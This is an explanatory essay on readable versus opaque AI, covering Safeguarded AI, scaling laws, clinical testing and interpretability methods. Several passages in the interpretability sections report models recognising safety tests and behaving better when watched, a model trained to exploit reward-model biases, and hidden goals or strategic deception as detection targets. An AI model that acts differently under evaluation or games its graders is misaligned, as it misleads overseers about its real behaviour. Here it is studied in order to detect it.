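Engineers write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, and epidemiologists do the same for epidemics, but nobody could write an adequate one for the world economy. Dalrymple and colleagues describe ways to learn a world model that people could read separately from the AI it helps check.

One approach is to have a language model write the world model as a program that includes probabilities. The language model stays opaque, but people can read and test the program it writes. The main difficulty is getting the program to predict accurately.

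Another starts from Bayes' rule. For a theory $T$ and data $D$,

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\,P(T)$$

Under Bayes' rule, a theory's probability after seeing the data is proportional to its prior plausibility multiplied by how strongly it predicted the data. This might help with the pneumonia records, which may fit the theory that asthma protects patients just as well as the theory that intensive care protected the asthmatics. If so, a learner following the rule would keep both theories. They disagree about whether an asthmatic would be safe at home, so a cautious system would not recommend discharging one.

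Computing these probabilities exactly is usually intractable, so researchers instead train a neural network to propose theories roughly in proportion to their probability. They can also favour theories that keep their meaning when translated into ordinary language and back. People would be able to read the theories, although the network itself would remain opaque.

By 2026 this research had not produced a general-purpose readable world model. Ammann's May 2026 plan still includes working out a common mathematical language for such models. A team supported by ARIA, a British research funding agency, has modelled drug supply chains, but it began by interviewing more than 80 people who work in them.

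### Safeguarded AI

ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal. He meant to build the mathematical tools, train specialised AI to use them, and demonstrate the results in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. The wider aim was international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks the guarantees first.

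Much of this plan has changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the specialised AI work because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon. The £18 million set aside for it went to the tools. ARIA also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems because, according to its *Safeguarded AI*, progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who now directs the programme, considers timely agreement on gatekeepers less likely and has turned to making society more resilient. The £59 million programme runs until the end of 2027, with £22 million going to eight cybersecurity projects.

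Under the current plan, AI agents write software together with proofs that it is correct. A small, trusted program checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust the agents. People concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, because a mistake there would make even a valid proof worthless.

A neural network that controls machinery can also remain opaque if it comes with a certificate that is easy to check. Suppose a reactor's temperature is $x$ degrees away from its target. If a checker confirms that the controller cuts $x^2$ by at least 10% at every step, the temperature must approach the target, whatever happens inside the controller. Engineers call a quantity like $x^2$ a Lyapunov function. Finding one for a complicated system is hard, but another neural network can search for it, and checking the result takes much less computation than finding it.

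Some of the cybersecurity projects aim to contain AI agents. But the programme now mainly uses opaque AI to make trustworthy software, which leaves Yudkowsky's complaint about the AI itself largely unanswered.

### Understanding a system doesn't make it safe

People can fully understand a system, such as a missile, that does harm. Conjecture acknowledged that cognitive emulation would do nothing to stop malicious users. A proof can also show that an AI meets its specification even if the specification omits something important.

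Supporters can reply that understanding still rules out particular failures. Leahy and Alfour imagine a social network whose hand-written code includes a line that reduces the popularity of users from an ethnic minority by 10 per cent. A court could find that line and identify who wrote it. If the line weren't there, an auditor could confirm that. A neural network might have the same effect without containing any such line. Hand-written code could still produce much the same result indirectly, through a rule about neighbourhoods, but the auditor could see that rule and test it.

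Proofs rule out failures more thoroughly, since they can cover every case in the world model, including cases nobody has tested. But they only cover properties that someone thought to specify. A proof that the pneumonia model's predicted risk never falls with age would not have revealed the asthma fault, which the researchers found by reading the rules.

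## The case for large opaque models trained on vast data

Conjecture and the Guaranteed Safe AI researchers were willing to accept weaker or slower systems in return for understanding them. Advocates of scale think this sacrifice is larger than it looks. They argue that for decades, programs that learned from more data with more computation have outperformed programs built on human understanding. Some add that people already rely on things nobody fully understands, such as many drugs, once trials show they work.

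### Predicting without a theory

The statistician Leo Breiman made an early version of the argument in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which divided his field into two cultures. One starts by assuming how the data were produced. For example, an analyst might assume that a patient's risk depends on a weighted sum of age and test results, then estimate the weights and read them as facts about the disease. The other culture treats the process behind the data as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts new cases well. Breiman argued that statisticians' almost exclusive commitment to the first culture had led to irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions.

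Breiman's point counts against readable models generally. If the assumed formula fits the world badly, its weights describe the formula rather than the disease. His example used records of 155 hepatitis patients. Logistic regression was wrong about survival 17 per cent of the time, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, 12 per cent. The two methods also disagreed about which inputs mattered most. Breiman believed the forest because it predicted better, though the gap amounts to only about eight patients.

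*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) applied similar reasoning to language. An informal and incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages, so Halevy and colleagues doubted that language would ever have neat equations like those of physics, and recommended relying on data instead. The Brown Corpus, a classic collection for studying English, has a million words, while the counts of word sequences that Google released in 2006 came from a trillion words of web pages. The web text was full of sentence fragments and spelling mistakes, but Halevy and colleagues thought the extra size made up for them because a collection that large includes even rare expressions.

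They had given up on finding a theory small enough to hold in one's head, but they were not yet arguing for opaque networks. The models they favoured were simple, often little more than tables of counts, and anyone can look up an entry and see what it means.

At an MIT symposium in 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this approach counted "approximating unanalyzed data" as success, which he thought was new in the history of science. Norvig replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* that engineering success is evidence, though not proof, of a scientifically successful model. He granted that nobody can understand billions of parameters by inspecting them one at a time, but thought people could still learn a lot from where a model succeeds and fails. The small network that did clock arithmetic with a Fourier transform illustrates why success isn't proof. It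 got its sums right, but nobody would take it as a theory of how people add.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known statement of the case is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay in which Richard Sutton argued from four historical examples. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards.

- In chess, most researchers tried to use human understanding of the game. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves.
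- In Go, researchers spent enormous effort on avoiding search. About 20 years after the chess result, programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves.
- In speech recognition, some entrants in a 1970s competition used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Statistical methods that did far more computation beat them, and deep learning later went further in the same direction.
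- In computer vision, early programs looked for edges and simple shapes that people had specified. Neural networks replaced them.

Each time, Sutton saw researchers build in what they knew, which helped at first and was satisfying. Progress then leveled off, and a breakthrough came from a method that could use more computation. This happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that improves with more of it will eventually overtake one that depends on its designers' knowledge. Sutton accepted that researchers could in principle pursue both approaches, but observed that time spent on one leaves less for the other.

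Sutton's four cases are a fairly small sample, chosen by an advocate, and all come from domains where data is plentiful. A program can play itself at chess or Go without limit, and speech and images are abundant. The pneumonia researchers had 14,199 patients and could not generate more. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks how far the class of problems that yield to search and learning extends, which Sutton doesn't answer in his essay.

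It is also not entirely clear which human contributions the lesson rules out. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so a three-by-three-pixel filter needs only nine weights per colour channel, whatever the image's size. Engineers chose this design because they knew that moving a cat to another part of the picture does not change what it is, which is human knowledge about vision, although very general.

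Later work suggests that even convolution may be optional. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained image networks that mostly did without it. These did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about a million images, but as well or better when trained on up to 300 million. So built-in structure can make up for a lack of data, but matters less when data are plentiful. This supports Sutton, but also suggests that structure should remain useful in fields like medicine, where nobody can collect 300 million examples.

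More importantly, the lesson favours computation, and a method can use a lot of computation without being opaque. People wrote the search procedure in the 1997 chess program, and an engineer could follow it. CORELS, the algorithm that found the three-line arrest model, also searches a huge number of possibilities, and nobody told it which facts about defendants matter. Sutton's histories count against programming in the *content* of an answer, but not directly against limiting the *form* of what a program may learn, for instance by allowing each neuron only a few connections. They would count directly against such a limit only if it stopped the program from improving with more computation. Researchers can measure whether it does, and some have for language models built to be interpretable.

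Sutton also claims that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wants people to build in only the methods for discovering them. That claim would rule out readable systems if it were true. But the four histories are evidence about which research methods won, and they don't establish that everything the winning systems learned is beyond human comprehension.

### Scaling laws

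Sutton's essay is a generalisation about history. A scaling law turns part of it into a formula. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the results with

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of words or word fragments in the training data. The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset were, because text is partly unpredictable. The second is the additional loss from having a finite model, and the third is the additional loss from having finite data.

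For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion fragments, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Making both numbers ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss to 1.69 + 0.04 + 0.09, or about 1.81 (the terms shown are rounded). This halves the part of the loss above the floor of 1.69. The (geometric) average probability the model gives to the correct next fragment rises from about 14 per cent to about 16 per cent, while the floor corresponds to about 18 per cent.

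Researchers at Epoch AI later found that Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the constants poorly. With Epoch's constants, the same enlargement cuts the avoidable loss by slightly more than half, so the general conclusion still holds.

A company deciding whether to spend heavily on training can train small models, fit a curve to their losses, and predict the loss of a much larger model without understanding how any of them work. For most of its history, research on interpretable systems has had no comparable forecast to offer investors. But the curve predicts average loss on text similar to the training data. It doesn't predict which abilities will appear, and average loss can fall while a rare and dangerous kind of error remains.

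### What the largest models can do

Large opaque models have produced strong results. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that had been open since the nineteenth century. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported formalisation of a broader claim, the generalised Riemann hypothesis, in the proof-checking program Lean. It also lists formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a gold-medal performance at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. The paper describes the leading language models as achieving breakthroughs in mathematics, programming and science.

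In medicine, OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, had already done better than doctors on a written test. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult case descriptions. Those with ordinary reference materials had a median score of 74 per cent, while GPT-4 by itself scored 92 per cent.

Nobody has matched these results with a system that people can follow from end to end. Advocates of interpretable AI therefore have to argue either that such a system is still possible or that people should accept less capable AI. They may not need either argument in mathematics, because a program like Lean can check a proof regardless of how the model found it. Most uses of AI have no equivalent of Lean, so people have to test whether the model's advice works.

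### Testing in place of explanation

Defenders of opaque models in medicine point out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because the relevant theory is nearly complete, but theories of disease are patchy, and plausible ones have done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed otherwise. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A got more cancer than those who didn't.

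If explanations are this unreliable, the argument goes, a hospital should care more about whether a model has outperformed the alternatives in a proper test. It should use the model only for the task and kinds of patient tested, just as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because people can read it will miss some diseases that the more accurate one would have caught. A readable model can also mislead doctors, who might take the pneumonia model's asthma term for a fact about asthma.

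Testing is demanding, and people often skip it. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before it had an independent evaluation. Sánchez recounts that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. The model was a form of logistic regression, so its simplicity did not prevent these errors.

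### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening is a good example of the testing approach done properly. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, a neural network first scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The network also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

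The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Researchers wanted to rule out that the AI raised this rate by more than 20 per cent.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
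| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial therefore met its target but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, as earlier analyses of the trial had reported.

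The improvement in the share of cancers found needs careful interpretation, because AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may have been slow-growing tumours that would have surfaced after the two years, so finding them early would be valuable. Others may never have caused harm. As Sánchez points out, the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so nobody yet knows how many of each there were.

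Even so, this is strong evidence that an opaque network can help people without anyone explaining its individual scores. It doesn't refute Rudin's rule, since the study had no readable model for comparison. The study also tested the network together with radiologists, in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography device. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) quotes Jessie Gommers as saying the results don't support replacing radiologists.

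The human check probably helped, because a radiologist can look at a marked area and judge it directly. Doctors find it harder to check a diagnosis written in fluent text. In the trial of 50 physicians, those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, hardly better than those who couldn't, even though the model alone scored 92 per cent. People don't reliably catch errors in images either. Sánchez also reviews an experiment with 27 radiologists, in which wrong suggestions presented as coming from an AI reduced the accuracy of the most experienced readers from 82 to 46 per cent.

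### A double standard?

Human experts are opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A judge who gives reasons for a sentence may have chosen it first and looked for precedents afterwards. A loan officer may be responding to an applicant's clothes without realising it. People don't expect either of them to describe the brain activity behind their decisions. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of machine decisions should give reasons, as people do in everyday life, and that demanding an account of the machines' inner workings could keep better systems out of use.

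In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people are no more transparent than AI, but replies that they are opaque in a more familiar way. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, so people know roughly what to expect from a judge whose reasoning they can't see. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, so they may fail in ways that no human would. For example, investigators have learned to look for the ways racist officials discriminate, but a model might discriminate in a way they don't know to look for.

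Hill's reply seems right about unfamiliar systems, but it makes the need for transparency depend on how much experience people have with a system. If a model had a long record in a particular job, the difference between it and a human expert would shrink. But companies replace their leading models within months, so one version's record may be a poor guide to the next.

### Cases that nobody tested

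These arguments rely heavily on tests, which cover only the cases someone tried. A randomised trial in which doctors followed the pneumonia model's advice might have caught its error about asthma, but only by sending asthmatic patients home and seeing what happened to them.

Language models have a version of this problem on much easier tasks. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote three close variants of each, giving 136 families of four, and put every question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The five models averaged 86 per cent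 on that measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 per cent.

Part of the drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with errors falling at random, would get 16 in a row only

$$0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$$

of the time. The real models did much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Clustering is good for consistency but awkward for testers, because the difficult question may look just like the easy ones. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers out of 108 tries, and the other three together accounted for 11 out of 324. Someone who had tested only those three would have concluded that the models could do the task.

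These figures don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. Nor does the exam show that people are more reliable. Individual volunteers got 91 per cent of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did, and nobody asked them to repeat each question or try the variants. The results do support Hill's point that people and models make different errors. People did worst on logic and arithmetic, and best on questions about pictures, where the models were weakest. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a harder test of vision, found accuracy on counting between 4.6 and 27.5 per cent, even among models whose overall scores were improving.

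Outcome testing therefore works best for a model like the Swedish network, which does one job on one kind of image for a population that researchers can sample. It is much harder to apply to the models with the most impressive results in mathematics and programming. People use those models for almost anything, so there is no fixed population of cases to sample.

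## The case for training first and interpreting afterwards

If tests can't cover everything people ask of a language model, researchers can also look inside it. Supporters of this approach would let developers train whatever works best and then study the result, as biologists study organisms nobody designed. Researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can record every number inside a model, change any of them, and run the same input again. The search for the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour is called mechanistic interpretability.

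### Probes and steering vectors

A probe checks whether a model's internal activity contains particular information, such as the tense of a sentence. Researchers run the model on thousands of sentences that people have labelled as past or present, and record the activity $h$ of one layer each time. They then fit a list of weights $\phi$ so that the weighted sum $\phi \cdot h$ is high for past-tense sentences and low for present-tense ones. If the sum also separates new sentences, the layer holds information about tense. Work of this kind flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

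A probe finds only what researchers thought to look for, and a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see what happens to the output. One way is to add or subtract a *steering vector*, a direction in that activity that corresponds to some concept.

The best-known success of steering came in 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers measured the difference in the model's internal activity between a prompt about being tested and a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted this difference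 while the tests ran. The rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. That figure is reliable only if the subtraction removed the recognition of tests and nothing else, such as the model's general caution. Nanda and colleagues call checking for such side effects a core difficulty.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features that nobody asked about. For each of a large number of candidate features, the autoencoder computes a strength $a_i$ from the layer's activity $h$, replacing negative values with zero. It then tries to rebuild the activity by adding up the features' directions $d_i$, each of length 1, in proportion to their strengths:

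$$\hat{h} = \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Training adjusts the directions and the way of computing the strengths so as to minimise

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity, and the second penalises the use of many or strong features.

The three arrows at 120° from the discussion of superposition show why the second term matters. Suppose the two neurons hold (1, 0). Feature 1 at strength 1 reproduces this exactly. Strengths of 2, 1 and 1 also do, because equal amounts of the three arrows cancel out. The strengths total 1 in the first answer and 4 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the first, which is correct. The penalty also causes a small error. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and only feature 1 in use, at strength $a$, the quantity to minimise is $(1-a)^2 + 0.1a$. This is lowest at $a = 0.95$, so the autoencoder slightly underestimates the feature's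 strength.

In a real model, the autoencoder has to learn the direction for each feature from a huge number of examples. Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. By 2024 they had used autoencoders to extract millions of features from large language models.

It is less clear whether sparse autoencoders help. Nanda leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 working on them. The team reduced the reconstruction error but couldn't work out what a lower, still nonzero error meant, so it turned to practical tasks. The researchers had predicted that a probe built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of,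 but that simple probes and steering vectors do better when researchers already have a concept in mind.

Some researchers now doubt that the extra network is necessary. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely, provided that people study each neuron together with the parts around it. One neuron they describe responds to Colorado and has a rare second role involving tornadoes. Their findings conflict with the common view, which Sharkey and colleagues share, that neurons are the wrong units to study. The work comes from the startup Goodfire, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that it particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire.

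### Tracing one answer

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. Attribution graphs are meant to show this for one prompt at a time. Most language models alternate between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and layers of neurons that process the information at each word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to build a graph for such a model.

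1. They train a replacement for the neurons, consisting of sparse features. The training makes the same trade-off as a sparse autoencoder, except that the features have to reproduce what the neurons compute.
2. They run the original model on a prompt and record where its attention layers looked and how far the replacement was off. They hold the attention fixed and add the errors back in as corrections, so that the output matches the original exactly.
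3. With those things fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum. Feature $s$ contributes $a_s w_{s \to t}$ to feature $t$, where $a_s$ is its strength and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection.
4. They remove features and connections that barely affect the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold while losing about a fifth of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and people group similar ones by hand.
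5. They suppress or boost groups of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento. The model therefore used Texas as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

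More surprisingly, the model planned a rhyme in advance when completing a couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found planned words like this in about half the poems they examined.

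These examples are the successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Without the corrections for error, the replacement model is a rather poor copy. On a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement matched the original's most likely next word in half of cases, though the test deliberately left out the easiest predictions. The corrections can't be interpreted, and matching the outputs doesn't guarantee that the replacement works in the same way. The graphs also don't show why the model's attention went to some words rather than others. When the model abbreviated "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph, probably because its effect passed through attention.

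The method can still find things that matter for safety. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that others had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the automatic graders used in training. One supposed bias was that reward models give higher scores to poems that end with a rhyme about the poem itself. Features for these biases were active in every conversation, even when they were irrelevant, and suppressing them cut the chance of such a rhyme from about 48 to 12 per cent. But they caution that the method would quite likely miss a dangerous computation, so finding nothing wrong with a model is only weak evidence that it is safe.

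Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and reading it takes far less work than using any of these methods. But it can only partly replace them, because the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Putting internal activity into words

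The most striking new method of 2026 describes a model's activity in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first receives the activity of one layer at one word and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original activity. Training rewards the pair for coming close, as measured by

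$$1 - \frac{\text{average squared error}}{\text{average squared error from always guessing the mean activity}}$$

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The Claude versions scored 0.6 to 0.8, which leaves 20 to 40 percent of the variation unexplained.

The score does not require readable English. The researchers got it by first training both copies on summaries from another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would attend to in a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

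The method proved useful when Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka, which suggested that the model already represented the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. This is a good result because the researchers could confirm it independently in the training data.

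The team also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without writing that it did. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions mentioned being tested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In real coding sessions, the rate was 4 per cent, and both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations. In another experiment, AI agents had to work out why the model trained to exploit reward models behaved oddly. Agents that could read the descriptions found the cause even without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But agents given only a search of the pre-training data, which contained the cause, also did well.

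The descriptions also contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes more than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring words more than claims that appear once. But they could check only claims about the text, and nobody has a comparable way to check claims about what the model believed.

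Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem is the training target. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out the activity, but not that the description is true. Suppose the first copy wrote "angry" whenever the activity represented someone in a hurry, and the second copy learned to read "angry" that way. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to reconstruction, which makes a code hidden in the exact wording unlikely. That test wouldn't catch the "angry" mistake, because a synonym or French translation of "angry" would be wrong in the same way.

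Their editing experiments are better evidence. They took the description of the activity at the line break in the "grab it" couplet, changed rabbits to mice and carrots to cheese, and had the second copy turn both versions back into activity. Adding the difference to the model's own activity made it end the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though only about half the time. In another experiment, the model's instructions offered a reward for even numbers, and it usually gave one although the user had asked for an odd number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. So some of the words do correspond to things the model uses, but the experiments don't show that any particular sentence in a description is true.

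Other tests are less encouraging. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training on Claude models, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that it rose on three open models as reconstruction improved. A modified training method limited the increase. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, instead reconstruct the source text from the activity and have a separate model answer questions about it, so that people can at least inspect the reconstructed text. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents predicted a model's behavior in altered situations no better with tools for reading activity than with the plain transcript. Generating the descriptions also becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand word fragments, because each description runs to about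 500.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic that needs less compute and lists single words. Researchers measure how a small change in a layer's activity would alter the model's final activity, at the current word and later ones, and average this over a thousand prompts. This gives one table of numbers per layer, which converts any activity in that layer into a ranking of the words it tends to make the model say. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five after an instruction to introspect deeply, the lens picked up "halfway", "done" and "consciousness", none of which the model wrote. During some safety tests, the lens picked up "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations sometimes brought out bad behaviour that had been hidden.

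The lens misses most of the model's features, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* adds that the lens finds variables but probably reveals little about how the model computes them. It may also work less well on small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that it performed worse than an older, simpler method at every layer of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium, though OpenAI released both models in 2019 and they are tiny by current standards.

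### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

None of these methods comes close to explaining a whole model, and researchers disagree about whether that should still be the goal. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues that it should in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information and can give a misleading picture, whereas a proper debugger shows the programmer several wrong assumptions at once. Seeing a model's internals would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that the model is honest or that it is scheming and waiting for a better moment.

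Gao's other reason is that future AI will probably differ a lot from today's. A fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working at any time, but someone who knows why it works can tell which changes would break it. So Gao expects understanding to be useful eventually, though he wants people to pursue it even when it has no immediate use.

He also thinks the field can measure progress. Researchers can replace a feature's real activity with the activity its written explanation predicts, then check whether the model still performs well. He says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of this test, so researchers have to use weaker ones and tighten them over time. His group has found much simpler circuits by training small models with few connections, which is a form of interpretability by design.

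One reader replied that no person could hold all the detail of a capable AI in mind. Looking up only the relevant parts doesn't solve this, because an answer could still be wrong if some unexamined part interferes. Also, when researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts compensate, which makes the results of experiments harder to interpret. The reader saw little reason to call the project ambitious if Gao would settle for answers that are merely more robust.

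Nanda and colleagues had reached a similar view when they announced Google DeepMind's change of strategy on 1 December 2025. The team dropped complete reverse-engineering as its main goal because it was disappointed by the progress, including its own. It now picks a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a measurable version of it in current models, and tries the simplest methods first. Its leading example is the Sonnet 4.5 case, in which the vector that worked best came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did not beat it, despite years of effort by the field. Nanda and colleagues don't want ambitious work to stop, but they would also judge it by whether it helps with a task.

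They accept that a measurable task can be a bad stand-in for the real problem. A lie detector that detects only explicit representations of "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. But they point out that a task can also test understanding directly. For example, one team can train a model to have a hidden goal and challenge another team to find it.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, argues that the pragmatic approach will gradually crowd out understanding. Its author separates two tests of research, whether it teaches people something true about a model and whether it improves a metric. Looking inside a model takes extra work, but under the pragmatic approach it has to compete with methods that skip that work. Research that teaches people something but doesn't outperform those methods loses support, and eventually nobody checks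 whether research passes the first test. The author thinks natural language autoencoders fail both tests, since nobody can trace which part of the model's activity produced which part of a description, and the description may include thoughts the model never had.

The second half of that verdict seems too harsh, given that the descriptions led Anthropic to real faults in its training data. The worry about which research survives is more convincing. If Google DeepMind had judged sparse autoencoders only by whether they beat probes, it might have overlooked their use in finding things nobody expected. Anthropic, long the leading advocate of full understanding, has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons included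 the need to investigate attacks by AI systems on real people and computers, and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down.

### Doubts about the whole project

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott would go further and cut back mechanistic interpretability generally. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists don't forecast by tracking individual molecules. They add that a leading model's parameters take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation were accurate, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller, so a short explanation must leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

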